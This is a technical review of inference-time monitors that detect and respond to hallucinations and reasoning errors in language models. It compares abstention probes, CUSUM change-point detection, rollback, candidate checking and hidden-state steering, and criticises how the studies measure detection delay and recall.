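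The experiments tested two models, Phi-3-mini and Qwen2.5-Math-7B, on grade-school problems (GSM8K) and competition problems (OlympiadBench). Each baseline decided once whether to abstain, either before the response began or at a fixed token (20 for GSM8K, 100 for OlympiadBench). One baseline used a similar probe, another asked the model whether it could answer correctly, and a third fine-tuned the model to signal abstention. The table shows selective accuracy on OlympiadBench when each method abstains on 90% of questions.

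| Model | No abstention | Best baseline, prompt only | Best baseline, token 100 | Probe at every token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3 | 0.16 | 0.34 | 0.33 | 0.64 |
| Qwen | 0.43 | 0.69 | 0.75 | 0.91 |

Without abstention, the two models answered 87% and 88% of GSM8K questions correctly. Selective accuracy, which counts only the questions they answered, rose to 92% at 10% abstention and 99% at 90% abstention. A probe trained on GSM8K did almost as well on OlympiadBench as one trained on OlympiadBench itself, though both datasets are mathematical.

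Abstaining this often may not be worthwhile, even when selective accuracy is high. With a fallback worth 0.3 per question, Qwen's reward at 90% abstention is 0.1 × 0.91 + 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.36, less than the 0.43 from answering everything. About 38% of the withheld answers would have been right. For Phi-3, the weaker model, the reward is 0.33, compared with 0.16 for answering everything and 0.30 for sending every question to the fallback. The monitor therefore adds only 0.03 to the reward from the fallback alone.

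Setting the threshold is easy if the user wants a particular abstention rate. A threshold chosen on held-out responses gave rates within 1.2 percentage points of the target on average. Setting it from the value of the fallback is harder, because a probe score of 0.3 need not mean a 30% chance of success. The scores were somewhat miscalibrated, so Davidov and colleagues had to convert them into observed success rates before comparing rewards.

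Abstentions came early. On GSM8K, at abstention rates of 60–80%, the median abstention came after 9–14 tokens and the mean after 16–34. Across both datasets, the monitor's token savings were 63–86% of a prompt-only probe's at 10% abstention, and 92–95% at 90% abstention.

These results may make early detection look better than it is. At 70% abstention on GSM8K, the best baseline at token 20 gave Phi-3 a selective accuracy of 0.871, no better than answering everything, while the probe at every token reached 0.975, even though most of its abstentions came before token 20, when it had processed less text than the baseline. This is probably because the probe scored the remaining responses to the end, including the final answer, and kept them only if the score never fell too low, whereas the baseline stopped checking at token 20. The probe also learned from every token of each training response,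 while the fixed-position probe learned from only one. A fairer test of early stopping would compare it with the same probe applied to complete responses, but the baselines don't include this.

The method works with any bounded reward. In a test on toxic text, all remaining responses were non-toxic when the method abstained 30% of the time, while the strongest baseline had to abstain 60% of the time to achieve the same result. Davidov and colleagues suggest that the fallback reward should also vary with progress, since a problem the model has nearly solved may be worth finishing even at moderate confidence.

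### Other responses to an alarm

A system can also try to repair the response. It can return to an earlier token and write a different continuation, as in *CUSUM-Shaped Inference-Time Monitoring and Targeted Re-Decoding for Quantized Small Language Model Reasoning*. It can check several possible continuations before choosing one, as in *Token-Guard* (Zhu, Rong and Luo, 2026) and *HalluCana* (Li, Dayanik and colleagues, 2024). Or it can change the hidden state from which the model writes, as in *FACTCHECKMATE* (Alnuhait, Kirtane and colleagues, 2024). The table compares these methods with withholding the answer, which Obeso and colleagues tested.

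| Response | Test | Gain | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Withhold the answer (Obeso and colleagues) | Llama 3.3 70B, short factual questions | Accuracy on attempted questions from 27.9% to 50.4% | Questions attempted fall from 76.1% to 19.1% |
| Roll back and rewrite (*CUSUM-Shaped Inference-Time Monitoring*) | 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model, MATH-500 | Accuracy from 54.7% to 56.4% | 5.1% more tokens |
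| Check candidate tokens (Zhu and colleagues) | Llama 3.1 8B, seven test sets | Word overlap with reference answers (F1) from 28.3 to 51.0 | About 12,100 tokens per answer, against 777 for ordinary step-by-step reasoning |
| Look ahead eight tokens (Li and colleagues) | Falcon 7B, biographies | Supported facts from 25.4% to 36.0% | Answers 56.3% of prompts, with six times the tokens per fact |
| Alter a hidden state (Alnuhait and colleagues) | Several models of 7 to 13 billion parameters, factual questions | Win rate 34.4% higher than the unaltered models' | About 1% more time |

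Obeso and colleagues' monitor replaced the answer with a refusal as soon as any token's probe score passed 0.5. Without the monitor, Llama 3.3 70B gave about 21 right answers and 55 wrong ones per 100 questions. With it, the model gave about 10 right and 9 wrong. The other four models lost between 46% and 71% of their right answers. Obeso and colleagues consider losing about half of the right answers impractical, because users expect an assistant to be helpful as well as accurate. Under Davidov and colleagues' reward, however, the monitor is worth using in some cases. About 20% of the withheld answers would have been right, so abstaining increases the reward if the fallback is worth more than 0.2. With a fallback worth 0.3, the monitor adds about 5.5 points of reward per 100 questions.

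CUSUM seems well suited to rolling back because its last reset to zero can be used to estimate where the trouble began. After an alarm, the controller returns to 64 tokens before that point and restores the model's stored state. It then rewrites the text with a penalty on repetition and a ban on suspect phrases. Alarms occurred in 339 of 1,500 attempts at MATH-500 problems. Rewriting turned 53 wrong answers into right ones and 28 right answers into wrong ones.

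Rolling back alone didn't help, so the gain seems to come from how the model rewrites. In one run, rollback with unchanged generation settings gave 54.0% accuracy, compared with 55.2% for ordinary generation. Rolling back a fixed 1,024 tokens gave 56.8%, compared with 56.2% for the full controller, so there is no evidence that CUSUM's estimate of the starting point was useful. The controller made no difference to accuracy on Omni-MATH, a harder set. Generating five complete solutions and taking the most common answer reached 70.0% on MATH-500, but used nearly five times as many tokens. The alarms were based on repetition and token probabilities, so the experiment doesn't show how well rollback would work after an alarm from hidden states.

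Token-Guard accepts a candidate next token only if it scores at least 0.4. The score is a weighted sum of the candidate's probability (40%) and the similarity between its hidden state and the average hidden state of the tokens accepted so far (60%). A candidate with a similarity of 0.7 and a probability of only 5% passes, because 0.6 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.44. The score measures how well a token fits the text, not whether it is true, so an invented date that fits well can pass. Later stages score and rewrite whole passages, and can return "cannot answer". Some of Token-Guard's improvement comes from prompts written for each dataset. Removing these prompts lowered the average F1 on two of the test sets from 56 to 44.

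HalluCana uses a classifier trained to recognise factual errors. The system first checks the hidden state at the end of the prompt and refuses to answer if an error seems likely. During generation, it checks only points where the next-token distribution has high entropy. It extends each of the three most likely next tokens into an eight-token continuation, and the classifier scores the hidden state at the end of each. The system rejects low-scoring continuations and weighs the rest by both score and probability.

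Multiplying the reported averages gives a rough idea of the trade-off per 100 prompts. Ordinary generation produces about 390 supported facts and 1,130 unsupported ones. The prompt check alone leaves 330 supported and 750 unsupported, and adds almost no computation. Adding the checks made during writing leaves 290 supported and 520 unsupported. Li and colleagues' method uses six times more computation than ordinary generation. The sixfold saving they describe is relative to SelfCheckGPT, which generates extra samples for comparison.

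Their experiments also show how false alarms accumulate. When the system checked every token instead of only the uncertain ones, the share of prompts it answered fell from 49% to 16%.

**Altering hidden states.** FACTCHECKMATE intervenes before the model writes anything. If a classifier predicts a wrong answer from the prompt's hidden states, a second network adjusts the hidden state of the last prompt token. This network is trained to bring that state closer to the one the model reaches after reading the question followed by the correct answer. The method adds about 3 seconds to a batch of 400 prompts that takes roughly 260 seconds. But the reported gain is a win rate judged by another language model, GPT-4o, so it doesn't measure how many wrong answers became right.

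This adjustment can't repair a response after an alarm at token 50. Alnuhait and colleagues compared it with an earlier method that adjusts hidden states at every step of generation, and the earlier method had a lower win rate for most models. This result is discouraging for repairs during generation, although the two methods also compute their adjustments differently, which could also explain the difference.

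### Text that the user has already read

Most of these experiments score only the final output. If an assistant displays each token immediately, a user may have read "14 June 1925" before the monitor reacts. Stopping generation then leaves the false date on the screen, and the user may still remember it even if the assistant deletes it.

One solution is to display the text a few tokens late. In the bridge example, an alarm at "1925" comes two tokens after the onset, so the system must hold back three tokens to hide the whole date. In general, the buffer must be one token longer than the detection delay. At 50 tokens per second, holding back three tokens delays the display by 0.06 seconds. A 13-token buffer, long enough for 90% of the entities in Obeso and colleagues' long answers, delays it by about a quarter of a second. The delay doesn't grow as the response gets longer.

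A buffer can also make the monitor more accurate. If the system holds back eight tokens, the monitor can read seven tokens past a suspicious one before deciding whether to show it. Detectors that smooth their scores using later tokens could then run in near real time. HalluCana's eight-token continuations serve a similar purpose, because the user never sees the rejected ones. When Li and colleagues shortened them to a single token, the share of prompts answered fell from 49% to 33%, although a higher share of the facts in the remaining answers was supported.

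The delay from rollback is harder to hide. In attempts where it raised an alarm, the CUSUM controller deleted about 940 tokens on average, or 19 seconds of text at the same speed. This matters little if the user sees only the final answer, but few people would accept such a delay in a conversation.

Even when the system hides an error completely, it is left with an unfinished sentence. If HalluCana rejects all three continuations after "which opened on", it writes a full stop. Li and colleagues didn't measure the effect on fluency. A gentler option is to leave the text in place and mark it, as Obeso and colleagues do in their examples by shading tokens according to probe score. A false alarm then briefly distracts the reader instead of removing a correct answer, so the system can use a lower threshold. None of these studies measured how readers respond to such markings.

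### A settled answer can be wrong

Some monitors instead stop a response because the model has already reached its answer and further reasoning is unlikely to change it. Earlier work on entropy in chains of thought used CUSUM in this way, to detect when a model becomes confident. Other monitors use e-processes, which are running measures of evidence that can be checked at any time. Both methods save tokens, but neither directly tests whether the answer is true.

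*Anytime-Valid Answer Sufficiency Certificates for LLM Generation via Sequential Information Lift* (Shihab, Akter and Sharma, 2025) compares the model with a deliberately weakened version, for example one without the retrieved documents. When the full model gives its tokens much higher probability than the weakened one does, the extra information is affecting the output. The method adds up this difference as the model writes and stops generation once the total indicates that the answer is sufficient. The guarantee limits how often it stops too soon. In the paper's tests, a stop is too soon if the sentence is incomplete or the current answer differs from the one the model would have reached at the end. Stopping at a wrong answer therefore counts as a success if the sentence is complete and the model would have ended with the same answer.

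Shihab and colleagues report that 13.2–22.7% of stopped responses had settled on a wrong answer, or 10.9% when the system also waited for the end of a sentence and a simple verifier's approval. Their separate accuracy figures suggest more errors, with 23% of stopped answers wrong on GSM8K and 31% on HotpotQA. A simpler rule, which stops when the answer stays the same across two sentence endings, was wrong 27% of the time on GSM8K and 30% on HotpotQA.

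*Calibration-Free Early Stopping for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via E-processes* (Lee, Han and Kim, 2026) describes a system that can either stop and answer or abstain. After each passage of reasoning, the system makes the model state its current answer and records how long that answer has stayed the same. It returns the answer when one e-process has collected enough evidence that this stability is above its recent trend, and abstains when a second has collected enough evidence that stability is falling. Across three models and four sets of mathematical problems, accuracy was 57% with at most half the tokens and 73% with all of them. A competing method that set its thresholds on 50 example problems reached at most 44% with half the tokens.

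The false-alarm guarantee here applies to changes in the stability signal. If a model misreads a problem in its first line and repeats the resulting answer ten times, the signal will be very stable, and Lee and colleagues' system may return the wrong answer with strong statistical evidence that it is stable.

A system could combine an answer's stability with an estimate of its correctness. If the fallback is worth 0.3, the system should return a settled answer with a 90% chance of being right and abstain on a settled answer with a 10% chance, since more reasoning is unlikely to help either. Davidov and colleagues' rule would abstain on a still-changing answer with a 25% chance, but the response may recover, so waiting a little longer could be worth the extra tokens.

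## When the evidence of an error appears and whether it lasts

The four approaches make different assumptions about when the signal of an error appears and how long it lasts. Wald's test needs a signal from the first token, CUSUM needs one that starts when the error does and lasts, a threshold needs only one clear peak, and the value of waiting depends on how often doubtful responses recover. Researchers have reported evidence of signals that exist before the answer begins, peak at the first wrong token, build up as an error spreads, or appear briefly at the error and then fade.

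### Before the answer begins

A detector can predict errors from the question, before the model writes anything. In *HALT*, Bhatnagar, Sun and colleagues (2026) trained a small network to predict from the hidden states of the question's tokens whether the model would answer correctly. Its AUROC averaged 0.81 across three models and four sets of questions. When the network used the answer's tokens instead, the average rose to 0.85, and the score improved for every pairing of model and question set. Guessing scores 0.5, so the question's tokens gave almost nine tenths of the improvement over guessing that the answer's tokens gave.

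In *Prompt Embedding Probes (PEP)*, a probe at the last position before the answer beat a plain linear probe on the finished answer in eight of nine combinations of model and dataset. But the early probe's training also adds a few learned vectors to the model's input, which make the hidden states easier to classify. The plain probe didn't have this advantage, so the result doesn't show that the answer adds no information about errors.

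Both detectors compare different questions, and some questions are harder than others, so a high score may reflect the question's difficulty. That may still be reason enough to send the question to a stronger model.

Akarlar (2026), in *Hallucination as Trajectory Commitment*, sampled 20 completions of each of 61 prompts from one small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, to separate the effect of the prompt from that of the generated answer. Predictions from the prompt's hidden states had a correlation of 0.78 with the share of hallucinated completions, which accounts for about 60% of the variation between prompts. However, 27 of the prompts produced at least two correct and two hallucinated completions. All completions of a prompt start from identical hidden states, so a probe that reads only the prompt cannot predict which ones will hallucinate.

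Evidence of an error can be present by the first step of reasoning. In *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Yuan, Su and colleagues (2026) trained linear probes to predict whether a solution to a mathematical problem would reach the right answer. For Qwen2.5-3B, the hidden state from the first step alone gave an AUROC of 0.787, compared with 0.800 for the complete solution.

That comparison used only 89 solutions, and the 95% confidence interval for the first step runs from 0.634 to 0.840. At the lower end, the first step would provide less than half of the full solution's advantage over guessing. The full-solution score is also uncertain, because the same model's probe scored 0.953 on a set of 200 problems. If 0.953 is used as the full-solution score, the first step provides 63% of the advantage. For DeepSeek-R1-7B, a reasoning model, the score was 0.686 for the first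 step and 0.852 for the complete solution.

Problem difficulty could also explain much of this. To control for it, Yuan and colleagues generated five solutions to each of 50 problems and found that wrong solutions tended to score higher than right ones to the same problem. But the scores appear to be for complete solutions, so the test doesn't show that a score at the first step can distinguish wrong solutions from right ones.

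The time course also differed between two sizes of Qwen. In the 3-billion-parameter model, the gap between the average scores of wrong and right solutions was largest (0.41) at the first step. In the 7-billion-parameter model, the gap grew from 0.11 to 0.38 over the solution.

### At the first wrong token

Snel and Oh found the clearest signal at the start of a hallucinated span. They took RAGTruth answers from Mistral 7B and three sizes of Llama 2 and recomputed the next-token distributions. They then tested simple measures, such as entropy and the probability of the written token, with no trained detector. They compared the first token of every hallucinated span with all faithful tokens, then repeated this for the second token, the third and so on. Entropy, the best measure, had an AUROC of nearly 0.8 for first tokens and only slightly above 0.5 for later ones.

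This makes sense for a measure of uncertainty. When a model invents the claim that a restaurant takes credit cards, it may be uncertain about the word "takes", but once it has written "credit", it is almost certain that "cards" comes next. Entropy is therefore low at "cards", even though that word is as unsupported as "takes".

As a rough estimate, a monitor that adds up entropy would need more than 100 later tokens to gain as much evidence as it got from the first. This assumes that scores on faithful and hallucinated tokens follow normal distributions with equal variance. Under that assumption, the first token's AUROC of 0.8 corresponds to about 0.71 nats of evidence, and a later token's AUROC of 0.53 to about 0.006.

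Itkin cites this result as support for the change-point view, but it supports only half of that view. The signal does change at the onset. However, CUSUM also relies on every later token adding evidence, and entropy provides almost none by the second token. A threshold that a single high score can cross suits this pattern better.

The pattern may not hold for hidden states. Snel and Oh suggest that hidden states could strengthen it. However, Gupta and Buscaldi's hidden-state classifier recognised later tokens more often than onsets, though the test was strict about the exact first token.

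The 0.8 may also be partly due to a token's position in its phrase. A correct name or date usually starts with an uncertain token too, whereas most faithful tokens are ordinary words in the middle of a phrase. Snel and Oh checked faithful text for a similar pattern, but they counted positions from the start of the response, not from the start of each name or date. They also found that the first token's detectability varied greatly between responses.

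Yeom, Sok and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination as Commitment Failure*, aligned 500 sentence-length answers from Qwen3.5-9B at the step where the model commits to an answer. They added up the probabilities of all tokens that could begin a correct answer. The total averaged 0.92 in correct answers and 0.77 in hallucinated ones. Its AUROC for distinguishing the two was at chance two steps before the commitment step, peaked at that step and returned to chance within a few steps.

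A live monitor cannot use this measure, because computing it requires the correct answer. The fall to chance is also weak evidence that the hidden states lose the signal. The total is close to zero wherever an answer could not begin, so it would drop even if the signal were still strong.

The short answers that Yeom and colleagues studied show why the exact onset of an error is hard to define. In 16% to 47% of hallucinations, depending on the model, the correct answer's opening tokens had a combined probability of at least 0.2. About 80% of these hallucinations began with a suitable token and went wrong afterwards, as when a model writes "Adam Levine" instead of "Adam Smith". A label on the whole name therefore starts before the error, as with "born in 2002".

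Akarlar also reports a sudden change. In 23 of 25 prompts, the next-token distributions of correct and hallucinated runs diverged right after the first generated token. But two correct answers that open with different words would also diverge there. Without a comparison between such answers, the result doesn't show that the error begins at the first token.

### Building up over a chain of reasoning

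In a long chain of reasoning, one wrong step can affect many later ones. *Streaming Hallucination Detection in Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) therefore gives each step two labels. The *step-level* label records whether that step introduces something wrong or unsupported. The *prefix-level* label records whether an error has compromised the reasoning so far. Suppose a model misreads a number in step 4, calculates correctly with it in steps 5 to 7 and fixes the mistake in step 8. Only step 4 has a positive step-level label, while steps 4 to 7 have positive prefix-level labels.

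Claude 4.5 labeled more than 200,000 steps from three open models. Lu and colleagues told it whether each final answer was right and discarded any chain whose last prefix-level label didn't match, so every remaining chain with a wrong answer ends in a state labeled compromised. Human reviewers checked 5% of the chains and agreed with over 96% of the labels.

The step-level probe reads an average of the hidden states in one sentence, in which the last token counts 2.7 times as much as the first. A second probe predicts the prefix-level label from the same average and the first probe's score. Its training includes a penalty for ignoring a confident step-level alarm:

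$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{sync}} = \sum_t \max\big(0,\; c_t^{\text{step}} - c_t^{\text{prefix}}\big)^2 \,\big(c_t^{\text{step}}\big)^2$$

Here $c_t^{\text{step}}$ and $c_t^{\text{prefix}}$ are the two scores at step $t$. Scores of 0.9 and 0.4 add 0.20 to the penalty, while scores of 0.3 and 0.1 add less than 0.004.

Lu and colleagues define *lag* as the number of steps from the first compromised step until the prefix-level score exceeds 0.5. In a 20-step chain that goes wrong at step 8, an alarm at step 11 has a lag of 3, and a missed error is given a lag of 13. This is one of the few direct measures of detection delay for hidden states, but they chart it only on a scale from 0 to 100 and don't give the number of steps. They also don't hold the false-alarm rate fixed.

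The table gives the paper's approximate figures for the first and last thirds of each chain, using step-level probes on Llama 3.1 8B with a threshold of 0.5. The last two rows can be calculated from the others.

| | Early steps | Late steps |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | 0.31–0.34 | over 0.80 |
| AUROC | 0.89 | 0.82 |
| Accuracy | 0.89 | 0.74 |
| Share of steps with an error (implied) | about 10% | about 55% |
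| False-alarm rate per correct step (implied) | 2–5% | about 35% |

Lu and colleagues conclude that evidence of an error is weak early in the chain and grows stronger. Recall does rise, but false alarms rise even faster, and AUROC falls, which means that the probe gets worse at separating wrong steps from right ones. Errors are more common late in a chain, as Lu and colleagues acknowledge. A probe that has learned this gives all late steps higher scores, so more of them pass the 0.5 threshold. At a fixed false-alarm rate, recall might well fall over the chain.

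The prefix-level results also support this. For Llama, the AUROC is 0.873 over all steps but only 0.727 at the final step, where every chain is equally far along. Part of the higher AUROC probably comes from detecting how late a step is in the chain.

In one example from Lu and colleagues, a model solving a puzzle about the order of five golfers wrongly declares two compatible clues inconsistent at step 12. The prefix-level score jumps from 0.24 to 0.52, but the labels don't mark an error until step 24. Lu and colleagues call the jump an early warning, though under their labels it is a false alarm. The lag is still zero because the score is above 0.5 again at step 24.

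In the other example, the question is when the author of "I think, therefore I am" lived. The model digresses into false claims about Descartes's birthplace at step 15, returns to the question at step 22 and answers correctly. The score peaks at 0.88 and is still 0.71 at the last step, eight steps into the recovery. A monitor with a threshold of 0.5 would have withheld a correct answer.

Akarlar reports a similar asymmetry after changing hidden states directly. Copying one hidden state from a hallucinated run into a correct run made the output hallucinate in up to 87.5% of 24 trials, while the reverse corrected at most 33.3%. Akarlar concludes that hallucinations are easy to start and hard to correct. But when the model simply answered the same prompts again, it was right only 10.4% of the time, so almost any disturbance might have made a correct run go wrong. The control experiments with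 other patches don't rule this out, because they all began with hallucinated runs.

*Structure and Redundancy in Large Language Models* (Ettori, 2026) also describes a gradual drift. Its monitor, EigenTrack, measures how the hidden states of recent tokens vary and passes the measurements to a small recurrent network. EigenTrack's AUROC rises from chance within the first few tokens and then levels off. However, about half of the test questions had no answer in the supplied text, so the cause of any error on those questions was already in the prompt. The rise may therefore show how many tokens EigenTrack needs for a stable measurement rather than when the evidence first exists.

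### A brief departure

Alvarez and Baheri propose that an error shows up as a brief departure from normal hidden states. Their method, GeoReason, follows a solution's path through the space of hidden states, with one point per step. They found that 83.9% of first wrong steps lay more than one standard deviation from the typical correct step, compared with 41.1% of the steps that followed. The hidden states often moved back towards normal even though the reasoning still relied on a mistake.

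The way GeoReason builds this map favours the finding, because first errors would stand out more than later steps even if the underlying difference were small. The "teacher" version uses the step labels to centre each solution on its own correct steps. It then picks the directions in which first errors differ most from correct steps, giving later wrong steps only a quarter of the weight.

Neither version works during generation. The teacher can't score a new solution because it needs labels showing which steps are correct. The student, the bidirectional network described earlier, needs no labels but needs the finished solution. On ProcessBench, the student located the first error in 34.4% of cases, compared with 68.7% for the teacher. A threshold on token entropy, which could run during generation, located it in 46.3%. When Alvarez and Baheri tested the student on a different language model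 from the one it was trained on, its AUROC fell to between 0.33 and 0.59.

Their theory does apply to a live monitor, because its guarantee doesn't depend on what happens after the first error. They prove that a threshold finds this error if the error's score is clearly higher than the scores of all the correct steps before it. The bound on the chance of an earlier false alarm grows with the number of those correct steps, so a late error is harder to locate than an early one.

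### When the text becomes faithful again

Hallucinated spans in RAGTruth last about 11 tokens on average, whereas CUSUM assumes that a change persists once it begins. At an ARL of 100 tokens, Itkin's recurrent CUSUM raised an alarm 11.5 tokens after the onset on average, and the linear per-token detector took 30.8 tokens, counting only the onsets they caught. Under the Markov model, about a third of spans last more than 11 tokens and 5% last more than 31, so many of these alarms must have come after the hallucination had ended.

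If late alarms count as successes, a monitor that raises alarms at random can appear to detect errors. For example, a monitor might raise alarms at random, once every 100 tokens on average, on a response with 50 tokens before the onset and 70 after it, roughly as in Itkin's data. It would raise no alarm before the onset 61% of the time, and in half of those cases it would raise one before the end. It would therefore be credited with detecting 31% of onsets, with an average delay of about 30 tokens. The linear detector also detected 31%, with a delay of 30.8 tokens. This doesn't prove that its alarms were random, since real false alarms cluster and onsets vary in position, but recall and average delay alone can't rule it out. If only alarms within 11 tokens of the onset counted, the random monitor's recall would fall to 6%.

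Engineers face the same problem with signals that vanish, such as a brief fault in satellite navigation. *Practical properties of the CUSUM process* (2025) defines a *transient change* as one in which observations follow a distribution $F$, switch to $G$ and then return to $F$. *Performance Bounds for Finite Moving Average Change Detection* (2017) treats an alarm after the permitted window as a miss. The aim is then to minimize the chance of a miss while limiting false alarms:

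$$\min_{\tau}\; \sup_{\theta}\, \Pr\nolimits_\theta(\tau \ge \theta + m \mid \tau \ge \theta) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sup_{k}\, \Pr\nolimits_\infty(k \le \tau < k + m_\alpha) \le \alpha$$

Here $\tau$ is the time of the alarm, $\theta$ is the onset and $m$ is the length of the window. The probability of a false alarm within any stretch of $m_\alpha$ tokens can be at most $\alpha$. The criterion no longer includes average delay. Alarms anywhere in the window count equally, and alarms after it don't count.

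Blaise Guépié, Lionel Fillatre and Igor Nikiforov studied a CUSUM that uses only the last $M$ observations. According to *Detecting an Intermittent Change of Unknown Duration* (2022), their 2017 work bounds the test's false-alarm probability and its probability of detection when the duration of the change is known. Their criterion covers only changes that start after the first $M$ observations, so it doesn't cover an error at the very start of an answer. A simpler rule, the *finite moving average*, adds up the log-likelihood ratios of the last few observations. *Optimal Sequential Detection of Signals with Unknown Appearance and Disappearance Points* (2021) reports that this rule performs as well as the windowed CUSUM when the permitted false-alarm probability is very small.

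The bridge sentence shows the difference. Suppose the sure-or-unsure signal is unsure for all three tokens of "14 June 1925". An ordinary CUSUM then rises from zero to 3.30, which is too low to set off an alarm at a threshold of 4.6. If the next word is sure and the two after it are unsure, the total reaches 4.80 and sets off an alarm at "two", in a part of the sentence that is true. This is a detection with a delay of five tokens under Itkin's scoring, but a miss with a three-token window.

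A three-token moving average drops the date's readings in time, but it uses little evidence. If it raises an alarm only when three tokens in a row show uncertainty, the wrong date triggers it in 22% of cases, with a false alarm about every 155 faithful tokens. If two in a row are enough, the date triggers it in 50% of cases, but false alarms come every 30 tokens. Waiting longer can't improve this, since the error supplies only three readings. Catching more wrong dates at the same false-alarm rate requires a signal that carries more evidence per token.

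*Probability-Maximizing Change Detection* derives the best rule for its own version of the window criterion, and that rule has this same short memory. The rule combines the evidence for every onset within the latest window, and its alarm threshold varies with the observations. The length of the window should depend on what the alarm is for. If the system buffers text before displaying it, the window is the length of the buffer. If the system only adds a correction below the finished answer, a much later alarm is still useful, and Itkin's way of counting is fair.

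### Separating the accounts

Much of the disagreement comes from the labels. Bhatnagar and colleagues label the whole answer, so their detector can succeed by recognising hard questions. Snel and Oh label spans with a beginning and an end. Alvarez and Baheri count every step after the first error as wrong, which makes the error permanent by definition, while Lu and colleagues allow the reasoning to recover. A wrong premise can affect everything that follows in a mathematical solution, but an answer that invents a bridge's opening date can still give the correct number of lanes. A lasting change is therefore a better assumption for mathematics than for RAGTruth.

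A peak on one token and a temporary deviation over one reasoning step could be the same event measured at different scales, because a step's hidden state is an average over many tokens.

One experiment could settle most of this. Researchers would sample many answers to each question from the same model, and keep the questions that produced both right and wrong ones. Annotators who don't know which final answers are right would mark where each error begins and ends. A probe's scores around each error could then be compared with its scores at the same point in a correct answer to the same question, for example where that answer gives the true date. This removes the difficulty of the question and the usual uncertainty at the start of a name or date. Each account predicts a different gap between the two sets of scores:

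| Account | Before the onset | At the onset | Later in the error | After the error ends |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Present from the start | Clear gap | Clear gap | Clear gap | Clear gap |
| Brief peak or excursion | None | Large | Small | None |
| Builds up | None | Small | Growing | Shrinks slowly |
| Lasting switch, as CUSUM assumes | None | Large | Large | Large |

The experiment should use hidden states and log-probabilities on the same answers, since the two may change differently as an answer is generated. It should report recall within several windows at a fixed false-alarm rate per response. RAGTruth can't supply the pairs, because it has only one response from each model to each input. Five samples per question are probably too few, since only 18 of 50 problems had both right and wrong solutions in Yuan and colleagues' test of the 3-billion-parameter Qwen.

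## Whether adding up evidence beats a good score for each token

Adding up scores across tokens can improve on a threshold for the latest score only if earlier tokens contain evidence that the latest score leaves out. Two studies test this by giving both kinds of monitor the same signals. Itkin compares them on RAGTruth, where hallucinated spans are short. Schirmer and colleagues compare them on mathematical solutions and harmful text, where one label covers the whole response.

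### Itkin's detectors

All of Itkin's detectors use the same 33 features for each token, and Itkin set their thresholds to give the same ARL. The simplest is logistic regression, which adds up the features with fixed weights and raises an alarm when one token's score crosses the threshold. The second also scores each token separately, but its score comes from 500 small decision trees, each trained to correct the errors of those before it. Unlike logistic regression, it can learn that a rare word matters only if the source doesn't contain it.

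The other detectors use the recurrent network described earlier. One thresholds the network's probability directly, and another runs CUSUM on the network's log-odds. A control uses the same network trained on tokens in shuffled order, so it can't learn anything from their sequence. The table shows each detector's average delay, in tokens, for the onsets it caught, with recall in brackets.

| Detector | ARL 50 | ARL 100 | ARL 200 |
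|---|---|---|---|
| Linear score, threshold | 30.7 (0.35) | 30.8 (0.31) | 35.9 (0.20) |
| Nonlinear score, threshold | 14.4 (0.38) | 17.9 (0.40) | 21.4 (0.33) |
| Recurrent network, threshold | 11.2 (0.26) | 13.4 (0.30) | 14.0 (0.27) |
| Recurrent network, CUSUM | 9.0 (0.19) | 11.5 (0.24) | 13.3 (0.32) |
| Network trained on shuffled tokens, CUSUM | 15.3 (0.17) | 15.6 (0.21) | 15.2 (0.29) |

At an ARL of 100, the recurrent CUSUM detects hallucinations 19.3 tokens sooner than the linear threshold. Itkin splits this difference into three steps. Replacing the linear score with the nonlinear one cuts the delay by 12.9 tokens (95% interval 8.8 to 17.0). Applying CUSUM to the nonlinear score cuts it by another 4.5 (1.8 to 7.1), to 13.4 tokens. Replacing the trees with the recurrent network, which also takes earlier tokens into account, cuts it by a further 1.9, but the interval runs from −1.0 to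 4.7, so this step may not reduce the delay at all.

The better score therefore accounts for two thirds of the gain and accumulation for about a quarter. When Itkin retrained the detectors with five random seeds, accumulation saved 3.4 ± 0.7 tokens and the extra context saved 0.9 ± 1.6. Accumulation also can't make up for a bad score, since the CUSUM built from a separate bell curve for each feature took about 41 tokens, ten more than thresholding the linear score.

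The experiment may understate how much accumulating evidence helps, because twelve of the 33 features already carry information from earlier tokens. CUSUM's 4.5-token gain is on top of what those features provide. Removing them from every detector would show how much a running total adds to scores that describe one token alone, but Itkin didn't test this.

### Faster alarms or easier hallucinations

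A more serious problem is that the detectors catch different numbers of onsets. At an ARL of 100, the nonlinear threshold catches 40% with an average delay of 17.9 tokens, and the recurrent CUSUM catches 24% with an average delay of 11.5. Suppose the nonlinear threshold caught the same 24% just as quickly, plus another 16% with an average delay of 27.5 tokens. Its overall average would still be 17.9, about six tokens slower than the CUSUM's, even though it caught more onsets and was never later on the ones both caught.

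The same doubt applies to accumulation. The table's cleanest comparison is between the recurrent network with and without CUSUM. At ARLs of 50 and 100, CUSUM raises alarms about two tokens sooner but lowers recall by six or seven percentage points. At an ARL of 200, it is slightly faster and increases recall from 27% to 32%. That would fit the theory, which favours accumulation when false alarms must be rare, but the differences are too small to be sure. In two other experiments at an ARL of 100, Itkin reports recall of 31% and 34% for the recurrent CUSUM instead of 24%.

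The CUSUM's recall rises as the false-alarm limit gets stricter because Itkin counts an alarm before the onset as a miss. If false alarms came at random, a monitor with an ARL of 50 would have only a 36% chance of raising none in 50 faithful tokens, compared with 78% at an ARL of 200. Raising the threshold prevents some of these early alarms, and at first the onsets detected as a result outnumber those missed because the threshold is higher.

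When misses count towards the average delay, the detectors all average between 56 and 66 tokens at an ARL of 100, so most of the apparent difference in speed disappears. But the random monitor from the previous section also falls within this range. It caught 31% of onsets after about 30 tokens, so if each miss counts as 70 tokens, its average delay is about 58. When a monitor misses around 70% of onsets, the average mostly reflects the length of the responses.

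The recurrent CUSUM still has an advantage over chance, since its successful alarms came after 11.5 tokens rather than 30. Recall within a fixed number of tokens, such as 5 or 11, would show this advantage properly.

According to Itkin's abstract, every detector catches under a third of onsets at this false-alarm rate, which contradicts the recall of 0.40 in the table. If each miss counts as a delay of about 70 tokens, a recall of 0.40 and a delay of 17.9 tokens give an average of 49, which is below the range of 56 to 66. Either the 0.40 is too high or the range leaves this detector out. If the 0.40 is right, the detector with the highest recall in the table doesn't use a running total.

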